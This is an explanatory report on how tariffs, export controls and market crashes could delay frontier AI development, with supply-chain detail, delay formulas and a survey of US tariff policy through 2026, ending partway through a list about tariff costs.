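# Do trade wars and financial crashes slow frontier AI development?

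## What does frontier AI need that a trade war or a crash could cut off?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The developers with the most computing power, or "compute", are probably all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, and the AI divisions of Google, Meta and SpaceX. They train and run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres.

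One company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the chips used for frontier AI, and buying and housing them costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A trade war could make the chips more expensive or block their shipment, and a financial crash could cut off the money to pay for them. Recent events make both plausible. In 2025 the United States raised its tariffs to the highest level in a century. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion in market value in a day, partly because of worries about AI spending.

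### Tariffs, export controls and bubbles

A tariff is a tax that an importer pays to its own government when goods enter the country. A US company that brings in a $100,000 server under a 25% tariff owes US customs $25,000. The company may absorb that cost or pass it on to customers, but it still gets the server. In a trade war, governments answer each other's tariffs and other restrictions with more of their own.

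An export control is a rule set by the seller's country that forbids selling a good or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The United States has applied such controls to sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. When officials enforce a control well, the buyer cannot get round it by paying more.

In a financial bubble, the price of an asset, such as a company's shares, rises far above what the business's likely earnings justify, because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. A crash follows when they stop expecting this. Bubbles are hard to identify in advance because nobody knows how much a new technology will eventually earn. A crash doesn't destroy equipment, so a chip keeps working after its owner's share price has halved. Share prices, the amount of compute companies build and the pace of technical progress can therefore move separately.

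### From chip design to data centre

Chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, provided about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Like most of its rivals, Nvidia does not make its own chips. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and produces a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout. The designer sends these files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies.

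Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. It is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its factories are in Taiwan. TSMC forms the circuits on thin discs of silicon, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build.

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. They ship it to TSMC, which packages it together with the processor. HBM now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

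Contract manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers. According to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, the Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron make most AI servers. A standard server holds eight AI chips, which cost around $50,000 each, and the largest Nvidia systems hold 72 in one rack.

Much of this last step has moved close to the US border. Taiwan supplied 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, by a bank's estimate in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers*. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports that China's share of US computer equipment purchases fell from 60.4% in 2017 to 2%. Mexico has mostly added a stage after Taiwan's rather than replacing Taiwan. Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146% in the year to June 2026, led by servers, according to S&P Global (2026), a financial data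 company. For example, the server maker Wiwynn, a subsidiary of Wistron, expanded production in Ciudad Juárez in 2024 and 2025 and then announced a $150 million plant on the Texan side of the border, as the Dallas Fed describes.

A server assembled in Mexico for use in the United States depends on several border crossings. The lithography machine used to make its chips went from the Netherlands to Taiwan, and the memory probably went from South Korea to Taiwan. The chips then went from Taiwan to Mexico, and the finished server from Mexico to the United States. A US tariff on servers is due only at the last crossing, but the government of an exporting country could stop the goods at any of the earlier ones.

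Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% went to China, including the chips that China makes itself.

### Electricity, researchers and money

A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity in the tens of gigawatts. Countries mostly generate this electricity themselves, but they often import the equipment that delivers it and removes the heat.

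*Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) tries to measure this wider dependence. Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a language model to sort more than 18,000 product codes in US trade data by their relevance to building and running AI infrastructure. The highly relevant group made up 23% of US imports in 2025. It came to $379 billion, with Mexico and Taiwan each supplying about a quarter, according to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026). Only about half of the group is computer hardware, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. The rest includes cooling systems, electrical gear and refined copper. Some of that copper surely goes into things other than data centres, so the total overstates what AI needs from abroad. Even so, a tariff that didn't apply to chips could still raise the cost of a data centre, although exemptions have so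 far covered most of these goods.

A trade war is less able to cut off the supply of researchers and engineers, because tariffs apply to goods. Staff also cost AI companies less than chips and computing time, which took 54% to 62% of total spending at the companies Epoch AI examined. Epoch AI could find figures for only three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai.

AI developers need money to turn the other inputs into working capacity, and they spend most of it up front. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, then $0.9 billion a year to operate. A company that runs short of funds is therefore more likely to cancel its next data centre than to switch off the one it has.

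The usual measure of this spending is capital expenditure (capex), the money that companies spend on long-lived assets. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres on the biggest scale. Published totals for 2026 differ mainly in which companies they include:

- Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts four companies and puts their combined plans at $720–740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier.
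- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which plans to spend up to $88 billion, and arrives at a total of as much as $828 billion. Amazon has the largest budget of the five at $220 billion, ahead of Google's parent Alphabet (up to $205 billion), Microsoft (about $170 billion) and Meta (up to $145 billion).
- The research firm TrendForce counts nine American and Chinese companies and forecasts $957 billion, rising above $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

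Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division.

The leading labs' own compute bills are smaller than the hyperscalers' capex but are growing faster. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion in compute spending for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Adding these sums to the capex totals would count some of the money twice, because the labs rent much of their compute from the hyperscalers, whose capex paid for it.

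### Four ways a shock can reach AI development

First, a trade war can make hardware more expensive. If a tariff raises the price of servers, a company with a fixed budget buys fewer of them, while one that can raise more money buys the same number and has less for other things. AI companies are used to rising prices. Nvidia's flagship chip went from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, and demand kept growing because the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A tariff works against this trend in price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar of hardware buys.

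The second is less hardware at any price. Chip production can grow only as fast as its slowest stage, and several stages have only one to three suppliers. If TSMC's factories stopped, or a government barred the export of HBM, a rich buyer could outbid others for existing stock but could not get new chips made. Chinese companies already face a version of this. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* describes the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market because of both American rules and Chinese policy. Milder shortages occur without any political cause. In October 2026 Microsoft had the money for its planned spending but cut the year's plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, as Fitzgerald records.

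The third threat is that capital becomes scarcer or more expensive. For years the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres with cash from their own businesses. But the combined free cash flow (operating cash minus capex) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. As their spare cash shrinks, the build-out depends more on lenders and investors. The labs already depend on them. Epoch AI points out in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that the largest labs plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits, though it judges financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

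A fall in share prices slows construction only if it reduces what companies are able or willing to spend, which it does not always do. In the same week as the trillion-dollar loss of October 2026, which was also partly caused by a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel, Amazon and Google told investors that they would spend more in 2027.

Finally, uncertainty can delay decisions even when nothing has yet become more expensive or scarce. A data centre is hard to resell and takes a long time to plan, so a company that expects the rules to change has a reason to wait. Nvidia's sales to China show how unsettled the rules can be. In April 2025 the US government started requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold there, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. The government granted licences in August, but they led to only about $60 million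 in sales. In February 2026 it licensed small shipments of a better chip, the H200, but Nvidia did not know whether China would let them in.

Uncertainty can also lead buyers to commit sooner. A buyer who fears a tariff next year may order this year, and one who fears a shortage may sign long contracts. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, which suggests it wasn't waiting for the uncertainty to pass.

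### The frontier labs and the firms around them

Most AI companies are not frontier labs. They include start-ups that build products on other companies' models, developers of smaller models, and cloud firms that rent out chips. A trade war or crash could ruin many of these companies and leave frontier development largely intact.

The distribution of compute is one reason. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 measure each lab's compute in H100 equivalents, meaning the power of one Nvidia H100 chip:

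| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% interval | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly parent company |
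| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to weaker language models, systems that rank posts and advertisements, and work in fields such as biology and robotics. If some of those users failed, a frontier lab could rent their chips. Labs already take over capacity that other companies built for themselves. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's AI company had built for its own models. The deal also covers part of a second site and costs up to $15 billion a year.

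The leading labs also have revenue from customers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). That gives them a source of money if investors pull back, which a start-up without sales would lack.

The protection is only partial. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so trouble at the cloud companies that build for them would soon affect them too. The share of chips held by other users, which the labs could draw on in a shortage, is also shrinking. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. By then, few other users would be left to take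 chips from, so a cut in world chip production would fall almost entirely on frontier AI.

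## How can a price rise or a funding cut be turned into months of delay?

A shock can delay a developer by weeks or years, depending on how fast its compute was growing beforehand. A 10% loss of compute takes a little over three weeks to make up if compute grows fivefold a year, but more than a year if it grows 10% a year.

### The arithmetic of delay

Two growth rates are enough for a first estimate of the delay. Each year, a developer's spending on compute grows by a factor s, and price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, grows by a factor h. If s = 3 and h = 1.4, the developer buys 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times as much compute as the year before.

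Now suppose that hardware becomes more expensive by a proportion p and the developer keeps to its planned budget. It can buy only 1/(1 + p) of the compute it had planned. Its compute then grows at the old rate from this lower level, so it reaches every planned amount late, by the time it takes to grow by a factor of 1 + p:

delay in years = ln(1 + p) / ln(s × h)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a cost rise of 15.6% (derived in the next section), the delay is 0.145 / 1.435 = 0.10 years, or about 37 days.

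This is a level effect, a one-off loss that leaves the later growth rate unchanged. Even if the higher price is permanent, the developer stays 37 days behind its plan. The price would have to rise to 4.2 times its old level to delay the developer by a full year.

A budget cut works the same way. A developer that halves its spending and then increases it at the old rate loses ln(2) / ln(4.2) = 0.48 years, or almost six months.

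A freeze is different. If spending stays flat for T years, the developer's purchases still grow by h each year because chips improve, but they miss the growth that would have come from spending. They end up short by a factor of s multiplied by itself T times. Once spending starts growing again, the lasting delay is:

delay in years = T × ln(s) / ln(s × h)

With the same numbers, a two-year freeze leaves spending at a ninth of the planned level and causes a delay of 1.53 years, or about 18 months. The fraction ln(s) / ln(s × h) is the share of compute growth that comes from spending. Here it is about three-quarters, so each year of frozen spending adds about nine months of delay.

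A freeze is a growth effect while it lasts, because it lowers the growth rate itself and the delay builds up. A permanent slowdown is worse than a freeze that ends. If spending doubled each year from now on instead of tripling, the developer would reach the compute it had planned for next year about five months late, and the compute it had planned for five years from now about two years late.

### What the latest growth rates change

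The values 3 and 1.4 are round numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year. Spending by individual companies gives other values for s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for the same month show compute spending growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. In May, Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers were increasing their capex by about 70% a year.

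| Whose compute | s | h | Compute growth per year | Delay from a 15.6% cost rise | Delay from a halved budget | Delay from a two-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 3 | 1.4 | 4.2× | 37 days | 6 months | 18 months |
| Frontier training runs | 3.5 | 1.49 | 5.2× | 32 days | 5 months | 18 months |
| OpenAI | 3 | 1.49 | 4.5× | 35 days | 6 months | 18 months |
| Anthropic | 4 | 1.49 | 6.0× | 30 days | 5 months | 19 months |
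| Hyperscalers | 1.7 | 1.49 | 2.5× | 57 days | 9 months | 14 months |

The products agree well with direct measurements. Epoch AI finds that training compute grows 5× a year and that the computing power of all AI chips sold grows 2.5×.

Faster spending growth shortens the delay from a cost rise because the developer recovers sooner. It hardly changes the delay from a freeze, because the developer also misses more growth while its spending is flat. The hyperscalers' spending grows more slowly, so a cost rise delays them longer, but a freeze delays them less because more of their compute growth comes from better chips.

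The estimate of h is fairly solid. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year, and across that range the delay from a spending freeze for frontier training runs would vary only between 17 and 19 months. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that performance doubles every 1.43 years and release prices double every 5.03 years. Dividing performance growth by price growth gives an improvement in performance per dollar of about 1.4× a year. The gains are uneven, though. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and those bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. A company that froze its spending just as a new generation of chips arrived would hardly notice the effect in the first year.

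The formulas also leave out factors that would soften the impact. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips and could absorb part of a cost rise or cut its prices in a slump. The formulas also track chip purchases, which would fall more sharply than the stock of installed chips. At 2.5× growth a year, about 60% of all the AI compute ever sold was sold in the latest year. If owners retired nothing, two more years of flat spending would still more than triple the total, compared with a sixfold increase on trend.

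### From compute to capability

A shock can delay what models can do by less than it delays compute, because researchers also find better algorithms, meaning model designs and training methods that reach the same performance with less compute. If these gains multiply the value of each unit of compute by a factor a every year, and the shock leaves a unchanged, then ln(s × h × a) replaces ln(s × h) in both formulas, which shortens the delays. With Epoch AI's figures for training runs and a = 3, the 15.6% cost rise delays capability by 19 days instead of 32, and the two-year freeze delays it by 11 months instead of 18.

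Estimates of *a* vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites 3× a year for pre-training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and 3.5× or 10× for the whole training process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2–6×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared other models with two generations of Meta's Llama models and got 4× to 8×, with one interval running from 1× to 10×. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower estimate of 1.6× when the data and the size of the model stay the same. The two-year freeze would delay capability by 14 months at 1.6×, and by less than eight months at 10×.

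The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. That matters to a company trying to catch up, but it is a weaker guide to how fast the leaders can advance.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000× over its sample period. At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000×, while algorithmic advances shared across the industry added a factor of only 7.5. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about four-fifths of those two gains combined. If that is right, a compute shock slows frontier developers much more than the companies behind them.

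### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The shorter delay estimates assume that algorithms keep improving at the old pace while compute falls behind. But algorithmic progress may slow too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

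Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the strongest form of this dependence. They measure capability by time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In the paper's forecasting model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and the only input to better algorithms is compute for experiments. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so algorithms improve at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. Under these assumptions, algorithms don't shorten the delay at all, and the two-year freeze delays progress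 by the full 18 months.

One part of the model was tested on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes built with the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. That supports the link between compute and capability, but the test can't show whether better algorithms need more compute, because algorithms didn't vary within each family.

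They also made a forecast from OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that completes them 80% of the time by seven years. These dates are outdated because the forecast assumes a time horizon that starts out doubling every seven months, and METR has since found doubling times of four to seven months, as Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. But whatever the starting rate, a lasting slowdown will delay distant milestones most, because the lost growth accumulates.

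Algorithmic progress might also depend on compute because some improvements help only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most current language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more compute as models grow, so a lab with flat compute would get less from discoveries like these. The 88% figure depends on extrapolating from smaller experiments to the scale of 2023.

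Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains favoured large scale, but they attribute this to labs expecting their compute to grow and so looking for algorithms that would suit larger models. If compute stopped growing, labs would have a reason to look for a different kind of algorithm. There is little evidence on how well that would work, because no frontier lab has had to work with flat compute for long. An attempt to use changes in the relative prices of researchers and experimental compute to estimate how far one can replace the other was inconclusive.

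A reasonable range for the delay from a two-year compute freeze is therefore 11 to 18 months, if a is about 3. The delay depends partly on staffing, because a lab's algorithmic progress would slow less if it kept hiring during the freeze than if it stopped hiring too.

### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would soon slow even without a shock. Investors don't know what AI will earn, so they prefer to increase spending in steps and see the returns on one step before paying for the next. Larger steps also have longer lead times, the time between deciding to build capacity and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes two to three years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five.

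Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Epoch AI said the effect could be less than half as large, and that investors might not wait for returns.

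So far, AI companies haven't waited to expand their computing power. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and its spending is still tripling each year. The largest known data centre had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 1.5 million by November 2026. Epoch AI originally expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects it to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028.

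The estimate of building times has held up better. Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, and the sites in an earlier Epoch AI survey took 1 to 3.6 years. Companies kept growing by starting new projects before the last ones were finished. In January 2026, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about a quarter of the computing power planned for that November. None of the seven other Stargate sites that Epoch AI was tracking or would soon track had working chips.

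The slowdown may still come. Epoch AI expects no site much larger than today's record holder until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to trend. Growth in new AI compute worldwide has fallen from about 6× in 2023 to 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further decline, but notes that they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Once the leading labs have taken over most of the compute that others now use, their growth will have to slow towards the industry's rate. The hyperscaler row of the table would then apply to them too, and a price rise would delay them by almost twice as many days as it delays Anthropic now.

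Lead times also delay the effects of a shock. A company that stops approving data centres today will still receive the ones it began last year, so a one-year halt might not leave it short of compute until about two years later. By then its funding may have recovered, but replacement data centres will take two more years to build. In the meantime, a lab can protect its next model by moving compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI thought this could sustain 5× growth in training compute for another one or two years, but would lead to fewer discoveries.

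### What if AI does the research?

AI models already do part of the work of improving AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If such agents speed up algorithmic progress, they raise a and shorten every delay. But they run on chips, so a lab that loses compute also loses some of the research work the agents do.

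Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback would make progress accelerate by itself, with no growth in compute or human staff, if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The recent gain per point is about 9%, based on Anthropic engineers who reported that AI made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect, but also that the gain per point is rising.

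Below the threshold, if the strength of the feedback stays constant, it doesn't change the long-run delay in months, because two effects cancel. Losing compute weakens the AI researchers, which makes the loss of capability larger. But the feedback also makes capability grow faster in normal times, so the lab regains lost ground faster.

Above the threshold, a spending freeze would do much less, because software progress would keep accelerating on the existing chips. In Tadepalli's model, this requires two things. AI has to take over more research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks left to humans slow the whole process. It also has to do more work per unit of compute, or a fixed stock of chips is spread too thinly over those tasks. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the simulations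 with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. His model covers only the compute used to run AI systems that do research. It leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, whereas Whitfill and colleagues base their whole forecast on progress depending on that compute.

A shock before the threshold would still delay everything after it. If a price rise delayed the start of the acceleration by a month, each later advance would also come about a month late, and by then AI would advance much more in a month than it does today.

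Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, so a lab whose next model is late may have less to spend on the one after it, unless investors cover the gap. In that case, a price rise would cause a longer delay than the formula implies, because it would slow the growth of spending as well as reduce what each dollar buys.

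## Have US tariffs slowed the AI build-out, and would they without the exemptions?

US tariffs have probably delayed the AI build-out by less than three weeks, because the government exempted most of the hardware. If it removed the exemptions and charged 25% on chips and servers, the delay would probably be one to three months.

### The forecasts of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on goods from almost every country. Over the next two trading days the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by about a tenth. On 7 April Fortune (2025) quoted Scott Bickley of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, who expected the uncertainty to "freeze most AI data center investment for the short term". He also thought the tariffs badly undercut Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan of OpenAI and its partners. Fortune (2025) had already reported in March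 that analysts feared budget overruns and delays.

The freeze didn't happen. On 9 April Trump suspended most of the higher country rates for 90 days, and by the end of June the S&P 500 had reached a new record. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend over $350 billion on AI data centres in 2025, according to *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. By spring 2026 the same four companies expected capital spending of $700 billion for the year, according to The Washington Post's *AI boom turns White House into a champion of foreign imports* (2026).

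But Bickley's forecast was never properly tested. It was for tariffs on nearly every component of a data centre, and within days the government had exempted the most expensive ones. The boom that followed shows that AI investment can grow under light tariffs, but it is weak evidence about how investment would fare under heavy ones.

In August 2025 Trump proposed a 100% tariff on semiconductors, which CSIS thought could raise the cost of AI servers by up to 75%. That tariff did not take effect either. CSIS also estimated that the tariffs then in force or under discussion would add $75–100 billion to the cost of AI infrastructure over five years, the price of 15 to 20 very large data centres. That is at most $20 billion a year, or less than 3% of what the four companies expected to spend in 2026.

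### Which tariffs apply to AI hardware?

Trump imposed the April 2025 tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Semiconductors were exempt from the start, according to the *TARIFF GUIDE* from Buckland, a customs broker. But most AI chips enter the country inside servers, so this exemption gave AI companies limited help. Two of Trump's trade officials, Peter Navarro and Jamieson Greer, publicly ruled out exempting any products, according to The Washington Post. But on 11 April the White House exempted computers and many other electronic goods.

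The exemption, mostly known as the one for phones and laptops, also covered AI servers for data centres, because laptops and AI servers fall under the same heading of the tariff schedule.

In January 2026 Trump added a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips and products that contain them. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* imposes it under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national-security grounds, but exempts chips for US data centres. As a result, importers paid almost none of this tariff on the $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026).

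The January tariff matters more for chips on their way to other countries. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but Thomson Reuters notes that the proclamation forbids such refunds. So Nvidia's H200 chips can incur the tariff if they pass through the United States on the way to China.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs, and Trump replaced them with a tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. According to the official *ANNEX I* (2026), the new tariff ran from 24 February to 24 July. The American Action Forum, a think tank, calculates that it exempted more than 60% of US imports, compared with 38% under IEEPA, and that the overall US tariff rate fell from around 14% to 10%. Computer hardware, networking equipment and chips stayed exempt.

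When the temporary tariff expired, the government turned to Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. It first taxed goods from 60 economies because they had failed to ban imports made with forced labour (Dimerco, a freight company). On 25 November, the US Trade Representative ruled that 14 economies burden American commerce by maintaining too much manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). The draft tariffs on these economies go up to 15% for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, 20% for China and 35% for Vietnam, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies, Led by Vietnam* (2026). None of these draft tariffs was in force on 3 December. The government is still investigating Mexico, which supplies about a third of US server imports.

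The draft tariff for Taiwan again exempts servers, chips and data-switching equipment, according to *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026). Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers are exempt only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete server rack from Taiwan would therefore enter free of the new tariff, while a company that imported power supplies and fans separately to assemble racks in the United States would pay 15% on them, or up to 25% under an alternative proposal. This would penalise the American assembly that the tariff is supposed to encourage. Companies can submit comments until 5 January 2027.

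A broader Section 232 tariff would matter more to AI companies. The January proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could reconsider the exemption. The government had not published the review by 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* reported that officials might scrap the exemption. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "targeted" policy in which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

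On 23 October the exemption was still in place and under review, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). The November proposal doesn't settle whether that exemption will last. It leaves out semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them, and its exemption for servers would not apply to a separate Section 232 tariff on servers.

### What the import figures show

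Waugh's study at the Minneapolis Fed is the best evidence on what AI companies have paid in tariffs. According to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), the study began when the bank's president, Neel Kashkari, asked why trade with Mexico had not fallen despite the tariffs.

Waugh used a language model to rate each 10-digit customs code's relevance to AI as high, medium or low, and to give a written reason. The model was given the codes and information on the industries that make each product. It rated 645 of the 18,364 codes as highly relevant. Waugh then reworded the instructions and also tried a cruder matching method without a language model. Horwich reports that the results were similar, which makes it less likely that they depend on one set of instructions.

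At the end of 2025, the effective tariff rate was 4.5% on AI-related goods and 12.1% on everything else. The effective rate is the duty owed as a share of the value of all imports in the group, including duty-free ones. About 69% of AI-related imports, by value, were on at least one exemption list. If all of those were duty-free, the average rate on the remaining 31% was about 15%, higher than the rate on non-AI goods.

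Under the delay formula, a 4.5% price rise delays frontier training runs by about 10 days and the hyperscalers by about 17. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the duties existed before 2025 and data centres also spend money on American goods and labour.

Imports of AI-related goods were 72.6% higher in 2025 than in 2023, while imports with low relevance to AI rose 2.5%. In January 2026, AI-related imports were 111% above their 2023 monthly average, and low-relevance imports were 14% below theirs. Waugh found that AI-related goods rose from 15% to 23% of all imports in two years (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2026).

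The two groups had grown at the same pace until early 2024, a year before the new tariffs, so the exemptions can't have started the AI import boom, although they may have helped it continue. Computer hardware, about half of the AI group, more than doubled. The group as a whole grew by 73%, so the other half, which includes cooling and electrical equipment, grew by about 50% at most. Tariffs may have held some of those goods back, but data centres also spend more on computers than on anything else, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

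They also don't separate prices from quantities. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) reports that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose to three and a half times its 2019 level. It concludes that servers have become more expensive and haven't grown in number. But a "unit" can be a small server or a rack with 72 of the newest AI chips, so the number of units can fall while the amount of compute rises steeply.

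Horwich's article puts AI-related imports at $379 billion in 2025, a figure that is almost certainly wrong or describes something narrower than stated. The United States imported $3.4 trillion worth of goods that year, so the 23% share given in the abstract of Waugh's staff report would be about $780 billion. The abstract gives no dollar total for AI imports.

Another of Waugh's results supports the larger figure for AI-related imports, $780 billion. He estimated that if AI-related trade had grown only as fast as other trade since 2023, US imports in 2025 would have been $265 billion lower and exports $71 billion lower, making the goods deficit about $194 billion smaller (Bove, 2026, *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market*). If AI-related imports had come to only $379 billion, the same growth rates would explain only about $154 billion of extra imports. The article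 may have given the figure for computer hardware by mistake, since hardware makes up about half of the group and $379 billion is about half of $780 billion.

### How a 25% tariff becomes a 15.6% tax

CCIA has published the most detailed estimate of what would happen without the data-centre exemption. It is a trade association whose members would pay the tariff, and it wants the government to keep the exemption and extend it to data centres below 100 megawatts, which don't qualify now. Its method appears in CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), from June, and starts with three numbers:

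- Computing equipment takes 78% of data-centre spending. Most of this is for servers (61%), and the rest is for networking and storage.
- The United States imports 80% of that equipment, the midpoint of a World Trade Organization estimate of 70% to 90%.
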